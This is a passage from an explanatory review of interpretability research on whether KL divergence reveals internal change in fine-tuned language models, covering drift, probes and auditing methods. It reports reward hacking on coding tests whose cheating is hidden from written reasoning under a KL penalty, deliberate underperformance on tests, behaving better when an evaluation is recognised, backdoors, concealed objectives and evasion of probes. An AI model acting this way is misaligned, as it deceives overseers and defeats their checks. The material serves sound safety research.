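In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on pooled activations from the starting model and all later checkpoints, so that each feature had the same direction throughout and could be compared across checkpoints. Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with GRPO for 600 steps and compared 13 checkpoints. They defined a feature's drift as how much its average activation on the last tokens of the prompts changed between the starting model and the final checkpoint.

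The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the end of the 28-layer model. Most of the change was in about ten features. The features that grew stronger were active mainly on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps and the symbols around formulas. Those that weakened were active on the people, objects and units in the problems, and on connecting phrases.

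These few features had a large effect on the measured score. Du and colleagues added the strengthened features' directions to the starting model's activations, without further training. The share of answers that were both correct and correctly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model trained with GRPO. Accuracy regardless of format was 27.5% for the starting model, 33.3% with the added directions and 30.8% after GRPO, and these differences are within the margin of error. Most of the gain in this short run therefore came from putting answers in the right format.

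Here a small internal change produced an obvious difference in the outputs, which is the reverse of a large internal change hidden by similar outputs. But the measurement could have missed larger changes. The autoencoder left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and changes in that part would not appear in the drift. Averaging over prompts also hides changes in a feature that becomes stronger on some prompts and weaker on others. The overlap between the sets of features active before and after training fell to 0.716 (1 would mean identical sets), a considerable change for such small average drifts.

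The size of the drift is also uncertain. Du and colleagues' comparison of different training runs lists drifts as high as 0.47 and 0.81 for single features under GRPO, well above the 0.060 they give as the maximum at layer 27. They do not reconcile these figures. The findings about which features changed are more secure, because the same kinds of formatting features also grew stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

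Longer training changed more than the format. Accuracy scored regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps from a checkpoint where progress had seemed to stop. In a separate, heavily trained run, the model learned to give little more than the final answer on its training problems, and its average response fell from 205 tokens to 9. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems from other collections, so KL divergence measured on the training prompts would have greatly overstated how much its outputs had changed on those problems.

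### Large changes with little effect

Developers may have little reason to worry about a large change inside a model if it has no effect on what the model does. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tests whether the layers that change most also matter most. The experiments fine-tuned four models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They did not include alignment training.

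The researchers measured change in the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The weights in an attention pattern sum to one, so KL divergence can compare the patterns before and after training. This internal divergence does not directly measure change in the model's output probabilities.

They estimated importance by removing task information from the input, for instance by masking the word "tedious" in a film review. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the importance score is

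$$S_{u \to v} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle \nabla_{a_v} L,\; \Delta a_v \rangle\,\big|$$

Here $\Delta a_v$ is the change in $v$'s activation when $u$'s signal comes from the altered input, and $\nabla_{a_v} L$ is the sensitivity of the task score $L$ to that activation. Their product estimates how much the score would change.

The layers whose attention patterns changed most often differed from those with the most important connections. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. To check the importance scores, the researchers disrupted the 400 highest-scoring connections, which reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The highest-scoring connections therefore matter more than average, but many others matter too.

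In a more direct example, G. and Lindsey steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's activations along the curve that tracks uncertainty about the next token. The curve covered a range of 0.93 nats, but output entropy on chat prompts moved by only 0.04 nats. Steering along the curve for surprise had a much larger effect. So at least one of the eight curves that ran in a new direction on the model's own answers barely affected how certain the model was.

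Du and colleagues identified a small set of features associated with arithmetic and removed it from the model trained with GRPO. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Activating the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that test. The features were therefore necessary for much of the trained model's arithmetic, but strengthening them in the starting model was not enough to reproduce the trained model's performance.

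A measure of distance can't distinguish these cases. To find out whether a change matters, researchers have to remove or reverse it and observe the outputs, including on prompts where a problem might appear.

### An RSA score that hardly moves

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, report that DPO left RSA almost unchanged while making models easier to attack. Their RSA does not compare the model before and after DPO, so this result does not show that behaviour can change a great deal while the internals stay the same.

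Li and colleagues used 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions to describe each action by ten numbers, for categories such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. Their RSA score measures how closely the similarities between actions in these numbers match the similarities in the model's representations, averaged over layers. A high score means that the model groups actions much as people do.

Before training, the four models they tested scored only about 0.05 to 0.06, and DPO hardly changed this. Such low scores leave the relation between the old and new representations almost entirely open. If two lists each have a correlation of 0.05 with a third, their correlation with each other can mathematically be anything from

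$$2 \times 0.05^2 - 1 = -0.995$$

up to 1. DPO could therefore have rearranged the representations extensively without making them any more or less like human judgements.

The outputs certainly changed. DPO taught the models to give the intended moral judgements, with accuracy reaching 69% to 78%. It also raised the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests:

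| Model | Attack success before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 6.0% |

The models must have changed internally to produce these results, even though the RSA score barely registered it.

Li and colleagues also trained the same models to match the human similarities directly, without rewarding any particular response. RSA rose to between 0.24 and 0.28, and attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 26.2% to 14.7%. When they shuffled the human judgements among the actions, the same training lowered attack success by only 2.3 points, so most of the improvement depended on the judgements themselves. During this training on Qwen3-8B, changes in RSA accounted for 86% of the variation in attack success. The relationship did not hold for DPO, which raised the same model's attack success by 11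 points while its RSA barely changed.

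## Experiments that vary how closely outputs are held

Comparisons of finished models rarely reveal how far apart the models' outputs were. A more direct test is to train the same model on the same data several times, changing only the strength of the KL penalty, and examine the internals each time. Where researchers have done this, keeping outputs closer to the reference model's has generally kept the internals closer too. But their training did not reward the models for changing internally while keeping their outputs fixed, so the results show only what tends to happen in ordinary training.

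### A stronger penalty on the same data

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming problems. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour that the training was not meant to affect, such as refusing harmful requests, agreeing with users' mistaken opinions and accepting shutdown.

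For two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers repeated SFT with a KL penalty at three strengths. The penalty compared the full next-token distributions of the trained and reference models at every position in the example answers. Each of the four combinations of model and task had 28 behavioural scores, for a total of 112. In the table, a score is equivalent if a statistical test places it within five percentage points of the original model's.

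| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Average change in score (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, while the weakest made little difference. Each setting had only one training run per model and task, so small differences between rows may be noise. The penalty applied to good changes as well as bad ones, so a stronger penalty could undo a score improvement from plain SFT.

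To see whether the internals followed, Elcock and colleagues examined seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each concept they collected pairs of contrasting examples, such as a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic reply, and averaged the representations of each group at one layer. The difference between the two averages, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, is the concept direction. They then compared its length before and after training:

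$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|_{\text{trained}}}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|_{\text{reference}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that training moved the two groups closer together. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 at $\beta = 0.05$ and rose to 0.92 with a stronger penalty. So strengthening a penalty computed only on mathematics answers also reduced an internal change on prompts about other topics, though this result comes from one concept in one model on one task.

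The ratio also measures only length, so it would miss a rotation of the refusal direction. Elcock and colleagues organise their results by $\beta$, not by the divergence each run reached, so their experiment can't show how much internal change accompanies a given divergence.

Across all the trained models, changes in the separation ratio correlated with changes in the corresponding behaviour. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.57 for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking, which means the ratio accounts for about a third of the variation in coordination scores and about 90% of the variation in power-seeking scores. A shorter direction went with a higher score for some concepts and a lower one for others, so a developer would have to establish the relationship for each concept before using the ratio as a warning.

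### Scores that recover while representations keep moving

However, Elcock and colleagues also found that during plain SFT, some behavioural scores, including sycophancy, moved away from the original model's early in training and later partly returned. The distance between the trained model's representations and the original's grew from each checkpoint to the next, even while those scores were recovering. A developer who tracked only the scores might have concluded that the model was returning to its original state.

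Elcock and colleagues suggest that early updates disturb many features the task shares with other behaviours, while later updates are more specific to the task and let some of those behaviours return. They did not test this explanation.

A small calculation shows how this finding can coexist with the strong correlations. Suppose that early in training a representation moves one unit along the sycophancy direction. Later it moves back to 0.4 units along that direction, but also moves two units along others. Its total distance from the starting point has grown from 1 to

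$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.04$$

although sycophancy itself has mostly recovered. A measure of one concept direction would show a return towards the reference model, and a measure of total distance would show the opposite.

A behavioural score close to its original value is therefore poor evidence that the model's internals are close to their original state. However, these runs do not show that a small KL divergence can hide a large internal change. They had no KL penalty, and the models' outputs on mathematics and programming could keep changing, so KL divergence from the reference may have grown along with the distance between representations.

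### An output penalty that limits hidden-state drift

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured more directly how an output penalty affects representations. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts about which country an invented place is in. Some places had names resembling those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

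Throughout training, they tracked the representations of real places that did not appear in the training data. They measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between a place's original and current representations at a middle layer. With 10,000 city-like names, plain SFT produced about 5% drift in the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. Drift then rose to about 11% as the model learned the invented facts, and its accuracy on real places fell by about 10 percentage points.

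When Kaplan and colleagues added a KL penalty towards a snapshot from early in training, the drift stayed near 5% and the model still learned the new facts. In a related experiment with real but unfamiliar facts, the penalty reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty.

A penalty on the distance between the old and new weights did not have this effect. At a comparable strength, it left forgetting near 10 points, and a stronger penalty interfered with learning the new facts. So the benefit did not come simply from limiting how far the weights moved.

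Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of memory. It stores each fact by linking the representation of a place, $k$, to the unembedding vector of its answer, $u$. One training step on a new place $j$ with answer $a$ then changes the logit of any answer $y$ for another place $h$ by

$$\Delta z_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

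where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average unembedding vector under the model's current prediction for place $j$. The last factor is the overlap between the two places' representations. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations. A KL penalty acts along the unembedding vectors, where this interference occurs. A weight penalty charges the same amount for any weight change of a given size, whether or not it affects the answers.

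The experiment with random identifiers is less reassuring. The identifiers' representations overlap much less with those of real places, and drift stayed near 5% even without a penalty. When the model learned a million facts about the identifiers, its accuracy on real places fell by at most 4 points. So a model can learn a great deal that hardly shows in tests on familiar names. The new content appears only when a prompt contains one of the identifiers, much as a backdoor appears only with its trigger.

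A drift of 5% could also include a meaningful change. If training added an unrelated component with a tenth of the original vector's squared length, the cosine similarity would be $1/\sqrt{1.1}$, or 0.953, and the drift would be 4.7%. Kaplan and colleagues' result shows that the penalty prevented the additional drift caused by interference between similar names. The result can't rule out a small new feature within the drift that remained.

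### Small divergence without a penalty

Models can also stay close to their reference with little or no KL penalty. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, RLVR changed the behavioural scores by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 5.0 for plain SFT. RLVR's penalty coefficient was only 0.005, a hundredth of the largest used with SFT. Coefficients in different objectives aren't strictly comparable, but reinforcement learning with no penalty gives a similar result.

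Shenfeld and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, setting the KL coefficient to zero. They compared the trained models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's, using CKNNA, the nearest-neighbour version of CKA. Among models that performed about equally well on the new task, similarity to the original was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT.

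Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, in many different ways. It can become perfectly accurate by dropping the failed attempts and keeping the successful ones in their original proportions. The KL divergence is then

$$\log\frac{1}{0.2} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

and no perfectly accurate model can have a smaller one. If SFT instead teaches the model always to give one particular solution that it would originally have given once in 10,000 attempts, the divergence is 9.2 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to its starting point. Real neural networks don't meet all these conditions.

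The outputs a model learns seem to matter more than the algorithm used to train it. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on answers from an RL-trained model, it learned and forgot roughly as much as the RL-trained model had. The high CKNNA score after RL therefore can't be credited to a KL penalty, but it fits the idea that small output changes usually accompany small internal changes.

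Other results from the same work weaken that idea. The close relationship between KL divergence and forgetting mentioned earlier, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, comes from a small image classifier. It had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it further on the digits alone. In their language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. With the small classifier they also tested whether other measures of change could predict how much the network forgot about clothing:

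| Measure of change | $R^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Distance between activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Distance between weights | 0.34–0.58 |

Activation distance predicted forgetting less well than KL divergence did, and its relationship to forgetting depended on the training method. Ordinary training can therefore change activations by different amounts at the same output divergence, even when nobody is trying to separate the two. Some of the extra activation change may have been harmless, because a raw distance also counts rotations and stretches that later layers undo.

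Counting changed weights is even less informative. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the common 16-bit number format, which rounds away very small updates. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically.

Low-rank training may also keep outputs close to the reference. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with LoRA and no KL penalty. In these short runs, KL divergence increased with the rank of the added matrices. A small divergence in a LoRA experiment may therefore be partly due to the low rank, in addition to any penalty.

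### Penalising internal features

A developer could directly penalise changes to a model's internals. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this approach with an output penalty. Emergent misalignment is a tendency to behave harmfully in many situations after training on bad examples from one narrow area. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend self-harm in response to an everyday question.

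Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers. The output penalty was a KL term with a coefficient of 0.1. The feature penalty, called LDIFS, penalized the squared distance between the model's activations and the original model's at every fifth layer. The table gives the percentage of answers to general questions that another language model judged misaligned.

| Training data | No penalty | KL penalty | Feature penalty |
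|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% |

The KL penalty prevented at least 90% of the emergent misalignment in every case, while the feature penalty had almost no effect. But the KL penalty also made the model learn less of what it was trained on in some tasks. Harmful answers within the training area fell by 31% to 62%. In a separate test of simplifying algebra in which the usual operators had swapped meanings, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy without a penalty and no more than 1% with the KL penalty. However, the model answered questions in Faroese slightly better with the KL penalty than without it. Each of these results comes from a single run.

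The feature penalty seems to have been too weak to hold the features in place, so this comparison does not show that controlling outputs is better than controlling features. At the strength used, the feature penalty hardly changed the algebra results or the harmful answers within the training area either. A fairer comparison would match the two penalties by how much they limited learning and measure how far the activations moved under each.

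It is also unclear what the KL penalty removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty. The penalised model may already have had a latent disposition toward misalignment, or the narrow data may quickly misalign any model once the penalty is gone.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, had more success with a feature penalty in reward models. Such a penalty makes sense there because a reward model condenses thousands of activations into a single score, and penalizing only that score would leave nearly every direction in the final representation unconstrained.

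They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on preference labels from a smaller model, and penalised changes to its last-layer activations. They then tested it on collections of human and AI preferences that it had not seen. After training on one collection, HelpSteer3, the penalised model judged 61.2% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data correctly, compared with 54.4% for the unpenalised model. On UltraFeedback, the penalty raised accuracy from 68.7% to 71.8%. A weight penalty raised it further, to about 72.9%, but reached only 57.1% on Anthropic's data.

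Le and colleagues tried three penalty strengths. The strongest kept the representations closest to the original, as measured by CKA and CCA, but the weakest gave the best accuracy and still allowed less drift than training without a penalty. Learning the task requires some internal change, so a developer who always chose the checkpoint with the highest CKA would often choose a worse model.

They also trained new linear probes to predict preferences from the frozen representations. The probes did better on the penalised model than on the unpenalised one, by about 4 points on HelpSteer3, 5 on Anthropic's data and 1 on UltraFeedback. The penalty had therefore made useful information easier to read, which a CKA score alone couldn't have shown. However, a Qwen reward model with the penalty did worse on Anthropic's data than one without it. Le and colleagues did not test an output penalty, so their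 results don't show whether it would protect internals better than the penalty they used.

### When the reward conflicts with the penalty

In all these experiments, the task required the models' outputs to change, and the weight updates that changed them also changed the models' representations. A penalty that weakens those updates will tend to reduce both changes, so the two will be correlated across runs. The correlation may not hold when training rewards a model for changing internally while its outputs stay the same, so these experiments may make output divergence look more trustworthy than it is.

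Davari and colleagues trained an image classifier to move its CKA scores towards arbitrary patterns, and it kept nearly all its accuracy. Researchers have also trained backdoored language models to stay close to their base model on clean prompts.

An ordinary KL penalty can create a milder conflict by accident. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported an example in June 2026, in which Golechha, Black and Bloom used reinforcement learning to train models on coding problems that were almost too hard for them. The test system had three loopholes that let wrong programs pass. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but the reward depended mainly on passing the tests, and the models learned to use the loopholes.

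Without the KL penalty, Olmo-3-32B generally described the cheating in its written reasoning before it cheated. With the penalty, it still cheated but usually did not mention it in its reasoning. This was consistent across three training runs. In a single comparison using Qwen-2.5-32B, the reasoning did not match the model's actions about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it.

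The likely reason is that the models did not need to write about a loophole to use it. The reference model rarely writes about cheating, so every such sentence adds to the divergence. With the coefficient of 0.02 used here, always writing a sentence that the reference would write once in 1,000 times lowers the objective by about 0.14. If the sentence doesn't make the cheating more likely to succeed, nothing offsets that reduction. The penalty therefore favours reasoning that resembles an honest attempt, even though the program that follows uses the loophole.

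Two changes to the training support this account. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the final program and not to the reasoning, the mismatch fell by about half. When they kept the original penalty but added a small one for reasoning that did not match the program, the mismatch almost disappeared. However, the models that openly described their cheating gave misaligned answers in other tests about three times as often as those that did not.

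The experiment is preliminary, and the same three loopholes worked on every problem, so the models may have memorised them. Golechha, Black and Bloom did not examine the models' representations, and the cheating was visible in the final programs, so this is not a case of internal change behind unchanged outputs. But it shows that a KL figure can be misleading when it covers mainly the reasoning. On those tokens, the model whose reasoning left out the cheating diverged much less from the reference than the model trained to describe it.

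## Finding latent dispositions from the inside

In the UK AISI experiment, the cheating was visible in the final programs even when it was absent from the written reasoning. A latent disposition doesn't show up in outputs on ordinary prompts, but it might still affect the activations, even while the model processes unrelated text. Researchers who compared trained models with their reference models found such traces easily after training on one narrow subject, but found few or none after broad training, which is closer to what commercial models go through.

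### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens, a method that requires both models and some text unrelated to the training.

Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from a general pretraining collection. At the middle layer, the researchers subtract the reference model's activations from the trained model's and average over the texts, separately for each token position $j$:

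$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{trained}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{ref}}(x_n)\Big)$$

Changes that vary from text to text mostly cancel out in the average, which leaves the shift common to all texts, $\bar\delta$. CKA and Euclidean RSA ignore this shift, so two models could have a CKA of 1 and still differ by a large $\bar\delta$.

The next step is to turn $\bar\delta$ into words. The logit lens multiplies it by the unembedding, as if it were a final representation, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope, which worked better, inserts a scaled copy of $\bar\delta$ at the end of a prompt that only repeats words, and records which token the model predicts next. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

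Finally, the researchers steer the trained model by adding a multiple of $\bar\delta$ to its activations at every position as it generates text. This exaggerates whatever the training added. They use the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained to favor cats produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee", and one trained on risky financial advice produced a suggestion to triple the risk.

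### An auditing agent and 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 specially trained models, built on seven existing models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and became misaligned more generally. Another six were trained to play a game in which they gave hints about a word without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

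Auditing agents built on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained to do. Some agents received the decoded tokens and steered answers, while others could only chat with the trained model and its reference model. A second language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad aim, and a 4 required details, such as the oven temperature in a false baking fact.

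| Evidence given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Found the broad aim (2 or more) | Found details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded tokens and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With internal evidence and five prompts, the agent was more than twice as successful on the broad aim as an agent with 50 prompts and no internal evidence. On details it was about 30 times as successful, but that ratio is imprecise because 1% of 33 models is less than one model.

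The advantage also varied by type of model. Chat-only agents did very well on the word-guessing models, which openly talk about their game. For the misaligned models, internal evidence without any chatting reliably exposed the bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of six cases. Every model in the test had an unusual training aim, so the grades don't show how often an agent would invent one for an ordinary model.

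### Traces of overfitting

Minder and colleagues raise the strongest objection to their own results. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its training loss by representing cake no matter what it is reading.

To test this, they took the trained model's activations and replaced only the component along $\bar\delta$ with the reference model's:

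$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{ref}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{trained}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

All three models the researchers tested became worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama, became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The third, a Gemma, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text too, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions.

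They then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the training data. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 documents about the false facts weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so there was less to find. The other two models still learned most of what the documents taught, but the traces mostly went away.

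Broad training is a mixture of this kind, with many subjects and aims. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace when they applied the method to ordinary chat tuning, and traces of intermediate strength in models adapted to a particular professional domain. A developer who applies the Activation Difference Lens to a broadly trained model and finds nothing has therefore learned little about whether the model has a latent disposition.

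The order of training also matters. For ten of the models, the researchers compared the narrowly trained version with the original base model instead of the chat model, so the difference included all the chat tuning. The agents did about as well as before. A narrow final stage can apparently mask the effects of all earlier training, which helps auditors find that stage but makes older changes harder to detect.

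*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, gives a related reason for caution. Auditing tools' results on models trained with synthetic documents often failed to carry over to models trained on chat transcripts or with KTO, a preference method described above. Triggered behaviour raises further problems, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adapts the Activation Difference Lens to look for it.

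### Evidence in the logits

The chat-only agents saw sampled text, which contains much less information than the full output distribution. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, a project that includes Minder, asked how much an auditor could learn from the logits alone. Their method has both models read ordinary web text and computes, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary,

$$\Delta^v(x) = z_v^{\text{trained}}(x) - z_v^{\text{ref}}(x)$$

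At each position, the method keeps the tokens whose logits rose the most, typically 100 of them. It then counts how often each token is kept across about 1,000 texts, with 30 positions per text. A token that is kept often, whatever the text is about, is a clue to the training.

This outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary texts for each training document. Agents that received the token lists also wrote better descriptions of the training. For these models, then, an auditor didn't need the internals, because the evidence was in the outputs, though among tokens so improbable that the models would hardly ever write them.

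A KL figure would barely register such evidence. Suppose the reference model gives "cake" a probability of one in a million in the middle of a news article, and training raises its logit by 3. The probability becomes about 20 in a million, which contributes

$$2\times10^{-5}\times 3 \;-\; 1.9\times10^{-5} \approx 0.00004 \text{ nats}$$

to the divergence at that position. A change of 3 in a logit could easily be among the largest in the vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues found that matching logits constrains a student's representation far more than matching probabilities does, and the same difference makes logits more useful for auditing.

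In a harder test, a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, trained it to conceal them, and asked teams to find the hidden objective. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the team with only ordinary chat access failed, but that another team found the objective without looking inside the model. This second team had no sparse autoencoders, but it had the training data and full control over sampling, and it succeeded by starting the assistant's reply with a fake private scratchpad.

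Kocher and colleagues ran their method on an open replication of that model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. The top tokens included words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matches a belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Words related to some beliefs appeared only with relevant texts. Colour words came up when the models processed Spanish or multilingual text, which fits a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. An auditor who didn't already know the beliefs would still have to get from "chocolate" to a theory about reward models, but the word would be a good starting point for questions.

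Other audits have gone badly. In one cited by Kocher and colleagues, two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors had to identify those models and tests, but they classified only one model correctly.

### Probes and persona vectors

The methods above look for any change. If a developer is worried about a particular trait, such as sycophancy or deceptiveness, it's more direct to test for that trait. A linear probe does this by computing a score from a representation $h$:

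$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ and offset $b$ come from labelled examples, and a score above some threshold raises an alarm. A concept direction can also serve as $w$.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are concept directions for character traits. Lambert explains that their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, from which an automated procedure produces contrasting examples. The persona vector is then

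$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Developers can monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations extend along $v$, or change it by adding $\alpha v$ to them as the model generates text, using a negative $\alpha$ to suppress it. Later work extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality, and found that adding vectors together combined their traits.

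The same vector can also be used to compare two models. If training has moved the average activation on ordinary prompts towards sycophancy, that movement will have a positive projection onto $v$, even if no answer has visibly changed yet. But a disposition that operates only in unusual circumstances may not shift the activations on ordinary prompts, and then the persona vector would not reveal it either.

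Evidence that such measurements give advance warning is thin. Elcock and colleagues found that changes in concept directions went along with changes in behaviour, and they recommend monitoring representations as a standard part of further training. But existing benchmarks could already measure those behaviours, so the experiments don't show that the directions reveal anything the benchmarks miss. The estimates were also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.82 for the correlation on coordination with other AI systems.

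*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts the clearest example of a concept direction exposing behaviour that ordinary tests missed, which comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with recognising an evaluation and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% rate had therefore depended at least partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

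The rate in real use could differ from 8%. It could be higher, because subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because steering puts a model into states that it might never reach otherwise, which could itself cause some of the bad behaviour. The rise from 0% to 8% is also not enough to tell which stage of training was responsible.

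### Rechecking a probe after training

A probe fitted to the reference model can fail on the trained model even if the outputs haven't changed, as in the earlier example where a rotation moved harmfulness from one neuron to another. If training moves a representation by $\delta$, the score of a probe with weights $w$ changes by $w\cdot\delta$, which the KL penalty does not include. A movement at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the probe, however large, while a small one along $w$ may matter a lot.

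A probe can also keep ranking prompts correctly while its alarm threshold becomes wrong. Suppose harmful prompts score $+2$ on average, harmless ones score $-2$, and the alarm goes off above zero. If training adds 3 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the average harmless prompt now scores $+1$ and sets off the alarm.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested both kinds of failure. Tsatsos fitted probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was an instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples that Deepseek had prepared with its larger model R1. He trained the probes on prompts from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests like "How can I kill a Python process?" with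 harmful ones that use the same alarming words.

The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes ranked prompts about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

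The angle $\theta$ between the old and new directions poorly predicted whether the probe still worked. If the two classes were round clouds of equal size and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation available in the new model, or 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights. In the reasoning models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

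The thresholds held up less well. For OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, the probes' false alarm rate rose from 29% to 42% on the base models to 38% to 68% on the reasoning models, with the threshold unchanged. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase.

These results are fairly reassuring for models trained under a KL penalty, because both kinds of successor had been trained heavily enough to change their outputs a great deal. Tsatsos also considered models trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations had hardly moved from the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, so these models couldn't be used to test the question. However, all the models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and nothing in their training encouraged them to evade a probe.

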